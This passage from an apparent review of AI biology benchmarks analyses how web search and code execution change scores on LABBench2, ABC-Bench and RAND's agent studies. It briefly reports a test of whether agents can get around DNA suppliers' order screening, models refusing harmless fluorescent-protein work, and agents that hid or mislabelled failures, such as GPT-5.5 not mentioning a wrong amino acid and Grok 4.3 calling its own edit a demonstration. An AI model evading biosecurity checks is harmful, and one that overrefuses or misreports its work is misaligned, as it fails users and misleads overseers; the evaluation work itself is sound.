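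GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, passed 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. The tasks with files or links may have been harder, so we can't conclude that the files or the tools for reading them lowered its score. Liu and colleagues did not run the same tasks with and without tools.

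GPT-Rosalind was particularly weak on tasks that required a numerical answer, passing only 14.8% of them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). OpenAI suggests this is partly because these tasks are graded more strictly, so a small slip can be enough to fail. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. GeneBench-Pro gives no credit for partly correct responses, so the two benchmarks' pass rates can't be compared directly.

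### Whether code caused the gain

*HeurekaBench* (2026), by Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, comes closest to comparing the same model with and without code. They tested Claude 4 Sonnet, on its own and as part of an agent called Biomni, on questions about single-cell datasets, which record gene activity in individual cells. The agent did substantially better on both open and multiple-choice questions. On its own, the model scored below 2 on the open questions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

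This comparison shows that the whole agent helped, but it can't separate the effect of running code from the effects of the agent's instructions and other tools. The other studies changed something else or made no such comparison.

| Study | What changed while the model stayed the same | Matched run without code? |
|---|---|---|
| *HeurekaBench* | The whole agent, present or absent | Partly |
| Fa and colleagues | Scaffold, input files, length of prompt | No |
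| Li and Ho | Amount of reasoning | No |
| *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* | Planning, memory and skills | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Koch | Nothing | No |

Fa and colleagues asked models to write a plan without carrying it out, and models with better plans tended to complete more steps. But they graded the plans on a separate scale from 1 to 5, so we can't compare the planning and execution scores to calculate how much tools helped.

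A run without code can still be informative, because a model that can't open the data file may be able to guess the answer. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench suggests that stored knowledge can contribute a lot. Its 99 questions have answers that can be checked independently, such as which organ a set of cells came from. Up to five experts tried each question, and 23 questions went unsolved. Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of those 23 on average. In transcripts from another model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes recognised a pattern or sequence that the experts had needed a program or database to identify. Opus 4.6 still used code to open the files, but it did part of the analysis from memory.

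Scores on the full set are now high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard on 5 November with 81.11%. On the hardest questions, however, a correct answer may be partly luck. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 five attempts at each question and had Claude Mythos Preview analyse the results. Among the questions Opus solved at least once, it succeeded at least four times on 86% of those that experts could solve and 44% of those that they could not. It solved another 44% of the second group only once or twice. Running the same questions without the data would show how many of those occasional successes were guesses.

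## 2026: the same biology tasks with and without tools

Most of the data-analysis studies did not test models without code for comparison. LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, comes closer to a proper test of what tools add. Laurent and colleagues, mostly at the research company Edison Scientific, gave leading models the same biology tasks with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution. The models' average scores were 15 to 26 points higher with tools. Search helped most with tasks involving papers, patents and clinical trials, and code probably helped with DNA sequences. No model answered half of the database questions correctly.

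### The tasks

Unlike in LAB-Bench, models write their own answers in LABBench2, and for many tasks they also have to find the source. The table lists LABBench2's 1,912 tasks, with the best score of any model on Laurent and colleagues' published leaderboard. A second copy of their leaderboard has different top scores for SeqQA2 and CloningQA, so the table gives both.

| Part | Tasks | What the model has to do | Best score |
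|---|---|---|---|
| TrialQA | 120 | Find a detail in one particular clinical trial | 93% |
| PatentQA | 121 | Find a detail in one particular patent | 91% |
| SourceQuality | 150 | Explain why experts left a study out of a review | 90% |
| LitQA3 | 168 | Find a detail in one particular paper | 85% |
| TableQA2 | 300 | Interpret a table, in three set-ups | 70–95% |
| FigQA2 | 303 | Interpret a figure, in three set-ups | 43–66% |
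| ProtocolQA2 | 125 | Find the error in an altered laboratory protocol | 62% |
| DbQA2 | 86 | Look up entries in biological databases | 45% |
| SeqQA2 | 400 | Analyse or design DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 44% or 53% |
| SuppQA2 | 125 | Find a detail in a paper's supplementary files | 37% |
| CloningQA | 14 | Design a complete DNA-cloning experiment | 36% or 43% |

The 603 figure and table tasks are 201 tasks, each presented in three set-ups, so LABBench2 has about 1,500 different tasks. SeqQA2's 400 tasks come from 20 templates, each filled with 20 different sequences or sets of data, so its results are less precise than results from 400 independent questions would be.

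FutureHouse used multiple choice in 2024 because it didn't think models could grade open answers reliably in most categories. In LABBench2, a model grades many of the answers. Programs check the sequence and cloning tasks, some of which have many correct solutions. One task is to design primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch of a longer molecule to be copied. A program simulates the copying with the proposed primers and checks the result.

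On comparable parts, models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. Some of this drop is simply the loss of lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, then on average

multiple-choice score = k + (1 − k) / 4

Suppose a model can answer 20% of the questions without tools and 80% with them. Its score on an open-answer test would rise by 60 points. If it guessed the rest on a multiple-choice test with four options, it would score about 40% without tools and 85% with them, a gain of 45 points. Tool gains on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

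### Average gains and the reasoning setting

The leaderboard gives average scores for five models with and without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26.4 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20.1 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16.0 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 | 26% |
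| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 14.6 | 22% |

Tools changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first without tools and third with them, while GPT-5.2 rose from fourth to first. A ranking from a test without tools is therefore a poor guide to which model will do best with them.

Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. The leaderboard labels the runs with tools "Tools + high", and the notes to Inspect Evals' rerun of tasks from Laurent and colleagues show that "high" is the reasoning effort. The runs without tools have no such label, so the models may have reasoned less in them. A difference in reasoning effort could change the scores a lot, as it did on GeneBench-Pro.

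On questions about figures, GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% without tools when it received each figure as an image. Its best score on the same task was 66.3%, presumably in the run with tools. Web search is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model already had the figures. Code might, because a program can enlarge part of an image, but more reasoning might explain it equally well. The difference of 9.9 points is also within the margin of error, which is about 13 points for 101 questions.

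The averages also cover slightly different tasks. The leaderboard divides LABBench2 into 15 parts, counting each figure and table set-up separately. The runs with tools cover 14 of them, and most of the runs without tools cover all 15. This can't matter much, because whatever GPT-5.2 scored on the extra part, its gain on the other 14 must be between 24 and 31 points. The weighting matters more. Each part counts equally regardless of its number of tasks, so one of the 14 cloning tasks affects the average as much as 29 sequence tasks.

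Inspect Evals' rerun suggests that the scores are reliable. It tested GPT-5.2 on six parts, and each score was within 4 points of the original. But it ran each part in only one setting, so it didn't remeasure the gain from tools.

### Where web search helped

Laurent and colleagues found particularly clear gains on papers, patents and clinical trials. In each case the model has to identify one document and find a detail in it, usually in the text. Anyone can read patents and trial records in full in public registries, while many papers are behind paywalls. This may be why the best scores on patents and trials are slightly higher than the best score on papers.

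Questions about supplementary files were much harder. Tools helped, but the best model still answered only 37% of them, compared with 85% of questions about the main text of papers. Laurent and colleagues suspect the cause is the variety of file types, which include PDFs, spreadsheets, data tables and images. A search tool that returns the text of a web page may never open these files.

The 90% on SourceQuality is harder to interpret. The questions come from 100 systematic reviews, in which experts collect all the studies on a medical question and reject the unsuitable ones. The model gets the research question and the identifier of a rejected study, and has to say why the experts rejected it. The reviews are free to read online and include these reasons, so a model with web search could find the review and copy the answer instead of using the scientific judgement that Laurent and colleagues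 intended to test.

The LABBench2 dataset is also public, so agents with web search might find the questions themselves. This is a bigger concern for newer models, because websites have had more time to copy the dataset, as they did with LAB-Bench.

### Finding a source and using it

A model that gives a wrong answer about a figure may have misread it or failed to find the paper. To distinguish these failures, Laurent and colleagues set up each figure and table task in three ways. The model gets an image of the figure or table, the whole paper as a PDF, or only the question, in which case it has to find the paper itself.

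| Best score | Image supplied | Paper supplied | Only the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 66.3% | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Tables | 95.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

All three figure scores come from GPT-5.2, so they show how one model did as the task became harder, whereas each table score comes from a different model. GPT-5.2 scored only 2 points lower when it had to locate the figure in the paper, a difference that could be chance. It scored another 22 points lower when it also had to find the paper, a drop well outside the margin of error.

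These scores give a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.2 obtained the right figure:

share obtained = score with only the question / score with the paper supplied = 0.426 / 0.644 = 0.66

The model obtained the figure about two times in three, assuming that it never answers correctly without the paper and that the papers it finds are no easier to interpret than the ones it misses. Even when it had the figure, it answered incorrectly about a third of the time.

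Even when a search tool finds the right paper, it may return the text without the figures, or only the abstract if the rest is behind a paywall. It's unclear from the three set-ups whether GPT-5.2 failed to identify the paper or identified it but couldn't open the figure. The 85% on LitQA3 suggests that models can usually identify a paper from a question, although LitQA3 uses different questions. Laurent and colleagues argue that extracting information from sources remains a major bottleneck even though models have become better at finding them. But for figures, GPT-5.2's result with the PDF suggests that much of the difficulty comes before the paper reaches the model.

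Models were also tested on DNA sequences that they got in the prompt, got in a file or had to find. They generally did slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores with files are too low because OpenAI's interface did not accept the necessary file types for that model. Models did very badly when they had to find the sequence, even with tools. Without tools, GPT-5.2 could only rely on memory and scored 9.5% on SeqQA2 in this set-up.

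Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools seemed to do better on the cloning tasks when the sequence was in a file. Laurent and colleagues think this is because the sequences are long, often 3,000 letters or more.

### Why a program counts better than a model

A simple calculation shows why length matters. In an invented DNA sequence of 3,000 letters, 1,257 are G or C, so its GC content is 1,257 / 3,000, or 41.9%. A model with code execution can store the sequence under the name seq and run one line:

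gc = (seq.count("G") + seq.count("C")) / len(seq)

The program checks every letter and returns 0.419. It would be just as exact with three million letters.

A model without code has to estimate. It may pick up that the sequence has somewhat more A and T than G and C. Suppose this impression is as good as an exact count of 100 letters chosen at random. The standard error would then be

sqrt(0.419 × 0.581 / 100) = 0.049

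or about 5 points, so the model's answer could easily be anywhere from 32% to 52%.

The model can do better by writing the sequence out in groups of ten letters and keeping a tally, but that means counting 300 groups. If it counts each group correctly 99.9% of the time, it will get all 300 right in about 74% of attempts, but at 99% per group that falls to about 5%.

Code doesn't remove this problem entirely. If the sequence is in the prompt, the model has to copy it into its code and can make mistakes there too. Even if it copies each letter correctly 99.99% of the time, about one in four copies of a 3,000-letter sequence will contain a mistake. One wrong letter hardly affects the GC content, but it can ruin a cloning design. If the sequence is in a file, the program can read it directly. This would explain why files helped with the long cloning sequences and made little difference on SeqQA2.

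### Sequence and cloning tasks with code

Laurent and colleagues call tool use a "great equalizer" on SeqQA2 and CloningQA, because the models' scores were much closer together with tools than without, as had happened with chemistry software. In their announcement, they tentatively attribute the gains on these tasks to code execution. Code execution is a more likely cause than web search, because a search engine can't count the letters in a new sequence, though it might supply a fact or formula for the calculation.

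The gains varied a lot within SeqQA2. Tools helped especially with tasks that depend on calculation, such as GC content and the speed of enzyme reactions. All the models did worst on tasks that require finding or changing a particular stretch of a longer sequence, such as designing primers. To design primers, a model has to decide where they should bind and which conditions they must meet before a program can check the design.

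The models' scores with tools were similar but not high. The best score on SeqQA2 was at most about 50%. Laurent and colleagues recommend giving models dedicated sequence software, like the tools the small model in *Aviary* used on the original SeqQA.

CloningQA, with 14 tasks, is too small to support firm conclusions. For each task, a model designs a whole experiment, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step, and a program simulates it to see if it would work. The top scores on the two copies of the leaderboard, 36% and 43%, are 5 and 6 tasks out of 14. One task can change which model leads, and each score has a margin of error of about 25 points, so a benefit from tools would have to be very large to show clearly. Safety refusals also lowered GPT-5.2's score in the rerun.

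### Database questions

DbQA2 was one of the hardest parts of LABBench2 with or without tools. GPT-5.2 answered 6 of its 86 questions correctly without tools. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of any model, 39, almost certainly with tools. The gap suggests that tools help a good deal, though it doesn't measure the gain from tools because the scores come from different models. Even the best model failed to answer more than half of the questions correctly.

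To choose which databases to include, Laurent and colleagues had a language model analyse 1,000 recent biology preprints and list where their data came from or went. Experts then edited the list and added to it, bringing the total to 43 sources. The questions are about obscure details, so that models can't answer from memory.

A web search can miss a database record because the database may show it only after someone submits a query in the right format. The model has to choose the database, use that database's name or number for the gene or organism, and pick the right entry from several with similar names. It could write a program to send the query, but only if its programming environment has internet access.

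In *BioTool*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the query step separately. They built a dataset of 7,040 questions, each paired with a query that retrieves relevant data from NCBI, UniProt or Ensembl, three large providers of biological databases. They used about four-fifths of the pairs to train small models to write queries, then tested those models and several leading ones on the remaining 1,408. The leading models had to rely on information in the prompt.

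| Model | Queries that returned data | Same, NCBI only | Result identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.4% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.2% | 76.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 85.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 73.3% | 58.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 97.8% | 94.8% | 42.4% |

One question was about genetic variants in a population of goats. Claude entered the species as "goat", and Ensembl returned an error because it only recognised the Latin name, capra_hircus. The trained Qwen model used the Latin name and the database's full label for the population, and got the data. Its query would still not count as identical to the reference query, because it used a different measure. The last column therefore understates how well all the models did.

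Running as an agent, Claude could have read the error message, looked up the Latin name and tried again. Gao and colleagues allowed only one query per question, so their results probably understate how well it would do as an agent. Other mistakes produce no error message. For example, if a query leaves out the species, Ensembl may return valid data about the wrong organism, and retrying will help only if the model detects the mistake.

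Training helped much less with unfamiliar queries. When Gao and colleagues tested Qwen on database functions missing from its training data, 93.0% of its queries returned data, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming. Much of Qwen's lead in the main test therefore came from practice with the same functions. A model trained on three providers would probably still struggle with many of DbQA2's 43 sources.

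### What the 88.4% figure means

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the right query leads to a better answer. GPT-5.1 answered the 1,408 test questions once without tools and once with the correct query and the data it returned. Two people with college-level training in bioinformatics compared the answers. According to the paper, answer quality was 88.4% higher with the data, but this figure is the difference between two win rates, where a tie counts as half a win for each side:

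adjusted win rate = wins + ties / 2

The answers with data won 90.3% of the comparisons, the answers without data won 1.8%, and the rest were ties. The adjusted win rates are 94.2% and about 5.8%, a difference of 88.4 points. These rates measure how often the annotators preferred the answers with data, not how much better those answers were, because a win for a slightly clearer answer counts as much as a win for a correct answer over an invented one.

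The figure is best read as an upper limit on how much a single database query could improve GPT-5.1's answers. GPT-5.1 didn't have to choose a database or write a query, and when it wrote its own queries, more than a third of them returned nothing. With queries from the trained Qwen model, the difference between the win rates fell to 69 points. Gao and colleagues did not have anyone judge answers based on GPT-5.1's own queries, which would show how much the tool helps it in practice.

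The questions also favoured the answers with data. Gao and colleagues started with working queries, had a model write questions that required the results, and discarded any question the results didn't help answer. Every question in the test could therefore benefit from one known query, whereas a biologist's question may need several queries or have no answer in any database.

The instructions for the run without tools put that run at a disadvantage. They told GPT-5.1 to give the most plausible answer when it couldn't know the exact record, and not to say that it didn't know. This would have encouraged it to invent details, which the annotators then marked down. It might have lost less often if it had been allowed to say it didn't know, though the annotators also rejected vague answers.

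The result still helps to explain the low scores on DbQA2. When GPT-5.1 had the right data, the annotators judged both answers bad in only 3.3% of cases, so it seldom had trouble using the data. Choosing the source and writing the query are probably the harder steps, just as finding the paper was the harder step for GPT-5.2 on questions about figures.

### Scores for newer models

Edison Scientific last updated the LABBench2 leaderboard in March 2026, according to its *Edison Advances* page. More recent results come mainly from model developers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page reports 54.9% on HLE-Verified, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, but that test covers the humanities and professional fields as well as science. Google's launch table also includes bioinformatics tasks, according to a review by Tabbit. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash on every test in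 the table with scores for both. These are Google's own results, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either gained from tools.

A new LABBench2 score is hard to interpret without knowing which tools the model had. A score of 50% would beat the no-tools scores of all five models on the leaderboard, but four of the five scored above 50% with tools.

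## 2026: agents that design DNA, run laboratory robots and use biological models

LABBench2 includes a few tasks in which a model designs DNA and a program checks the design. In 2026, SecureBio and RAND published studies in which agents did more of this practical work, such as designing DNA for a supplier to make, programming a laboratory robot and operating other AI models that specialise in biology. The agents often succeeded, and on SecureBio's tasks they scored well above human experts, although the experts had to work without their usual design software. Neither SecureBio's benchmark nor RAND's study of biological models included a run without tools, so they don't measure how much the tools helped.

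### The ABC-Bench tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that SecureBio wrote for agents. In the fragment design task, the agent gets a file with a long DNA sequence. Suppliers can make DNA only up to a certain length, so the agent has to divide the sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. It can run Python and other commands but can't search the web.

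In the robot task, the agent writes a Python program for an OpenTrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that moves small volumes of liquid between the wells of a plastic plate. The program must carry out a routine reaction that joins pieces of DNA. For this task the agent also has web search and the manufacturer's simulator. Some of the work is simple arithmetic. For example, if a well held DNA at 20 nanograms per microlitre and the reaction needed 60 nanograms, the program would have to tell the robot to move 3 microlitres. The agent must also load the right equipment, move the liquids in the right order and set the temperature and time.

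The third task tests whether agents can get around the checks DNA suppliers make on orders. Most of the models that attempted it scored lower than on the other two tasks but still above the experts' average of 0.22.

A program grades each answer against several criteria and gives partial credit, so a score of 1 means the answer met all of them. Each model did each task ten times.

| | Fragment design | Fragment requests refused | Fragment design, refusals as zero | Robot programming |
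|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | – | – | 0.20 |

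### Refusals and the averages

Liu and colleagues left refusals out of their averages, which suits a test of ability because a refusal is little evidence of what a model can do. The "refusals as zero" column multiplies each published score by the share of requests the model attempted, which is closer to what an ordinary user would get. The ranking depends heavily on this choice. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when refusals are left out but sixth when they count as zero, behind the much older Claude Sonnet 4, which refused nothing.

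Leaving refusals out gives a fair estimate of ability only if the refused requests were about as hard as the others. They may not have been, because the task has several versions, for example with different DNA sequences, and a model might refuse some more often than others. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 42% of requests and got everything right on those, so its score without refusals could be anywhere from 0.42, if it would have failed all the rest, to 1.00, if it would have solved them all. The same range for Claude Opus 4 is 0.34 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues mark scores as low-confidence when a model refused at least half of the requests, which applies to three of the eight fragment design scores.

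They counted a run as a refusal if the developer's software returned an error that made the refusal clear, or if the agent mentioned safety concerns and submitted nothing or only part of an answer. They used a language model to find the second kind in the transcripts. An agent that did half the task and then stopped for safety reasons was therefore left out of the average instead of getting partial credit.

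Refusals hardly affected scores on the robot task. Only GPT-5.4 refused any of the requests, and counting its refusals as zero would lower its score from 0.73 to 0.66.

### The comparison with experts

The human scores come from biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or DNA cloning, and two years of Python. SecureBio paid them $200 per task, allowed up to five hours for each and told them not to use AI. It checked for AI use with screenshots and by comparing their answers with AI-written ones. They spent 175 hours in total on the three tasks. SecureBio counted answers from twelve people for fragment design and nine for the robot task.

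All eight models beat the median expert on every task they attempted. On fragment design, however, the median expert was easy to beat. Liu and colleagues report that the experts averaged 0.33, with a standard error of 0.12, and give each model's percentile among them. These figures fit one set of scores, in which one expert got 1.00, four got 0.75 and seven got 0. If those were the scores, the median expert scored zero, and five of the twelve experts did at least as well as Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

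Many qualified biologists scored zero, some of them because of programming errors rather than mistakes about biology. The experts had to write a Python function that could divide any DNA sequence, whereas the agents only had to submit the pieces for one sequence. SecureBio corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before grading, but a deeper bug could still make an answer fail even if the biology was sound.

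Liu and colleagues say that an expert would more naturally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, and that the emphasis on code may have lowered the human scores. In effect, they compared agents that had suitable tools with experts who had to work without their usual ones. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* also identifies coding as where the models most consistently outperformed the experts.

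Some other differences favoured the models. SecureBio revised the models' prompts several times to improve performance, while the experts got no feedback on one task before starting the next. The researchers suspect that early feedback would have led some experts to spend more time checking their answers. The experts also had less reason to check than FutureHouse's participants, who earned a bonus for each correct answer, because SecureBio paid for reasonable effort rather than a high score.

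One difference favoured the experts, whose instructions contained more biological guidance than the models' final prompts. This guidance had helped earlier models, but later ones did better without it. SecureBio's software can still run the experts' version of each task, so testing the models on that version would be an easy way to make the comparison fairer.

The models' lead on the robot task looks larger. Six of the eight outscored every expert, and the other two outscored all but one. But the experts' average is imprecise because there were only nine of them. Claude Sonnet 4 beat that average by 0.31, with a margin of error of about 0.33, so its lead could be due to chance. SecureBio also didn't require the experts to have any experience with laboratory robots, and a good molecular biologist may never have programmed one.

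Most of these models were better than this group of biologists at writing code for two molecular biology tasks within five hours, but that doesn't show that agents outperform experts at designing DNA. To find out whether the models are also better at the biology, SecureBio would have to let the experts use their normal software, as it recommends for future studies.

### The robot in a real laboratory

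A program can pass in a simulator and still fail on a real robot. In June 2025, SecureBio therefore had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for an OpenTrons Flex, a different robot from the one in the benchmark. The reaction used a commercial kit that included standard test DNA.

A person gave the model the kit's instructions and webcam photographs of the robot, and told it what each well contained. The model worked out the volumes and wrote a program. The person didn't edit the code. When the robot's software rejected it, they copied the error message back to the model and asked for a new version. Most errors involved the exact name of a plate or the commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the message once.

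SecureBio did this three times. Once the programs compiled, they ran without further errors, and DNA sequencing confirmed that all three reactions had joined the DNA as intended. Three successes are too few to establish a high success rate, because a system that worked half the time would still succeed three times in a row with a probability of one in eight.

The model did better in the laboratory than in SecureBio's simulated tests, which seems odd because real equipment usually adds ways to fail. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulated tests, although it had the manufacturer's simulator. In the laboratory, the person kept returning error messages until the program compiled, so the model couldn't skip this step.

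This explanation is plausible. Coscientist had also corrected a wrong robot command in 2023 after consulting the manual. But the two tests differed in other ways. The model in the laboratory test had photographs and a different robot, and SecureBio judged success by the finished DNA instead of grading the code. A reaction may work despite a small volume error that a grading program would mark as wrong.

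If the explanation is right, the benchmark partly measures whether a model checks its work on its own. A scaffold could do the person's job by running every program in the simulator and returning the errors to the model before accepting an answer. That might have raised o4-mini-high's simulated score without any change to the model. It would help the newest models less, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already got perfect scores on the robot task.

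OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, have connected a model to laboratory work on a much larger scale. According to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), GPT-5 helped design and run more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins outside living cells. The researchers report a 40% improvement on the previous best result. Scientists and laboratory equipment also contributed, so the 40% doesn't measure the gain from giving GPT-5 access to a laboratory.

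### What a run without tools would add

Every model tested in ABC-Bench had tools, so we can't compare scores with and without them. Only the robot task allowed web search, but the two tasks are too different for us to estimate the gain from tools by comparing them.

SecureBio could easily measure the gain from code execution, because the experts' version of each task requires a program, which a model can write without running it. SecureBio could grade the first program a model writes, let the same model run and correct it, and then grade the corrected version. In the laboratory test, some of o4-mini-high's programs didn't compile until it received the error messages, so its gain could be large, while a model that writes a correct program on the first try would gain nothing.

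Web search probably contributed less than it could have. On the robot task, agents regularly looked for the kit's instruction manual, which their search tool could find but not open. The experts could read the manual online, so SecureBio put a copy in the agents' working folder. Otherwise the score would have depended partly on a fault in the search tool, but the copy also meant that agents didn't have to retrieve the most useful document.

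AI developers use ABC-Bench to test models before release, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists two ABC-Bench tasks among its biology tests. The same choices about tools and refusals therefore affect the scores that developers publish.

### Agents that choose and operate biological models

Some specialist tools are AI models trained on biological data such as protein sequences. Researchers use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design a new protein. Many have no simple interface, so the user has to find the right files, prepare the data and choose the settings. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study published in June, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this work, using seven models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

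The first part tested whether an agent can choose a suitable tool. RAND wrote 61 questions and asked each in two formats, one with a list of 53 tools and one without. In 32 of the questions, RAND described only a function, such as generating protein structures. With the list, six of the seven models scored above 80% on these questions, which is too high to be due to lucky guesses among 53 options. All seven did slightly worse without the list.

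The other 29 questions described a specific biological goal that carried some risk, and many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse. RAND wrote the two sets of questions separately instead of adding a goal to the same questions, so the second set may just have been harder. The agents could search the web in both sets, and RAND didn't repeat the questions without search, so the results don't show whether the models already knew the tools.

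In the second part, agents had to operate two biological models, which RAND had already downloaded. The first was EVEscape, which scores mutations in viral proteins. RAND removed the published results from EVEscape's files and asked agents to reproduce some of them. An attempt succeeded only if the final number was within 0.01 of the correct one. Many of the AI models that attempted the task had high success rates, and failures were often due to a single mistake. In the failed attempts that RAND read, the agents had usually understood the software's purpose and taken a sensible approach.

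### Protein design with ESM3

The second biological model was ESM3, which designs proteins. In one test case, agents had to use it to design a new version of green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that laboratories commonly use as a marker. RAND checked six things, including whether the agent had used the right ESM3 functions and whether the new protein had a suitable length and differed enough from the original.

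Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview met all six criteria in some attempts but not others. Claude often produced a protein of the wrong length because it overlooked gaps in the input file. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a protein that began with the wrong amino acid and didn't mention the mistake, even though it was visible in the output of its own tools. As with the corrupted files in BioAgent Bench, the agent didn't act on evidence of a problem in its prompt.

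Grok 4.3 failed in a different way. When it found no graphics processor on the computer, it often concluded that ESM3 couldn't run, although the instructions specified that the ordinary processor was enough. It then edited the sequence with its own Python code and called the result a demonstration. Because Grok often didn't use ESM3, its low score is little evidence of how well it could have operated the tool.

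More detailed prompts helped with the fluorescent protein. When RAND stated the expected length, one of the main causes of failure disappeared, and when it listed the amino acids the protein needs to glow, nearly all the agents kept them. But extra detail didn't reliably help with EVEscape, and agents given more detail did worse at redesigning an influenza protein. The hints were mostly about biology, while many of the failures came from handling data. The influenza result is also hard to interpret because refusals removed most of the attempts by two of the strongest models.

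RAND graded how the agent used ESM3 and didn't test whether the new proteins would work, so an agent could get a perfect score by running the software properly even if the protein was useless. ChemToolAgent's scores on reactions, by contrast, depend on whether the specialist program's output was right.

Some of the designs look plausible. RAND examined three new versions of the fluorescent protein that were among the closest to the original in predicted shape, though they shared only 37% to 55% of its sequence. Some of the amino acids needed for glowing remained even though the prompts hadn't listed them, but RAND warns against crediting the agents for this. Agents often chose at random which parts to keep, and ESM3 may have restored others by itself. Nobody made these proteins, so we don't know whether they glow.

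SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes similar results from another benchmark, ABLE, in which agents could use AI protein-design tools but did so inconsistently. Neither result shows how much the language model adds to the design software. To measure that, researchers need to compare an agent with a fixed program or a person using the same software. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) comes closer to this comparison, with 76 protein-design tasks that include human baselines and baselines without a language model.

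### How far RAND's results reach

RAND's agents worked alone from a single prompt. RAND thinks a person who asked follow-up questions and checked the results could have prevented many of the failures, even without knowing the software beforehand. SecureBio's laboratory test supports this, since the person there only had to pass on error messages, but RAND didn't test whether such help would work. Its study also had no human baseline, so it can't show whether an agent would do better than a biologist following the software's instructions.

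In other ways the tests were easier than real work. RAND had installed the software in advance, and each task used only one biological model, whereas a full design project would use several and then test the results in a laboratory. The ease of the tests may also be why models with freely downloadable weights did about as well as the leading commercial models on the fluorescent protein. RAND points out that its criteria were too basic to reveal a difference in more advanced design work.

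RAND concluded that web search had very little effect, if any, when agents operated EVEscape or ESM3, because the software's own files already contained what the agents needed. It had given different models different search tools, so it checked the transcripts to see whether this had affected the scores. Few findings in these studies show what a particular tool contributed, and this one comes from reading transcripts, not from runs with search switched off.

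On most tasks involving viral proteins, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused or were blocked by a safety filter. RAND didn't try to get around these refusals, so the scores don't show what the two models could do, and the refusal rates don't show how well the safeguards would withstand someone who did try.

### From a DNA design to glowing bacteria

RAND had studied DNA design a few months earlier in *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, a report by Brady, Lee and colleagues. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, reports that eight models designed DNA using a simulated laboratory machine for making DNA. One target was the gene for a green fluorescent protein, and the other came from an influenza virus.

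Models released before GPT-5 consistently made one small mistake that would have stopped the pieces from joining correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably avoided it, and their designs also passed a review by experts. ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), a short entry on the report, notes that every model, including the older ones, produced biologically coherent DNA in at least some attempts.

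Claude Sonnet 4 was among the older models, yet it scored 0.96 on fragment design in ABC-Bench. The results probably differ because the two studies used different ways of joining DNA. A high score on one DNA design task is therefore weak evidence about performance on another, even when the two look similar.

RAND also had one design made. An agent running on o3 designed DNA for the fluorescent protein and wrote a laboratory protocol that needed only minor changes. Bacteria given the assembled DNA glowed green. This result shows that an agent's design can work but not how often it would, since o3 was one of the models that usually made the joining mistake.

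Refusals limited this study too. Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 refused every request involving influenza. Claude Opus 4 and o3 also refused about half of the requests for the harmless fluorescent protein, which were ordinary laboratory work.

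## 2024 to 2026: trials in which people used AI for biology

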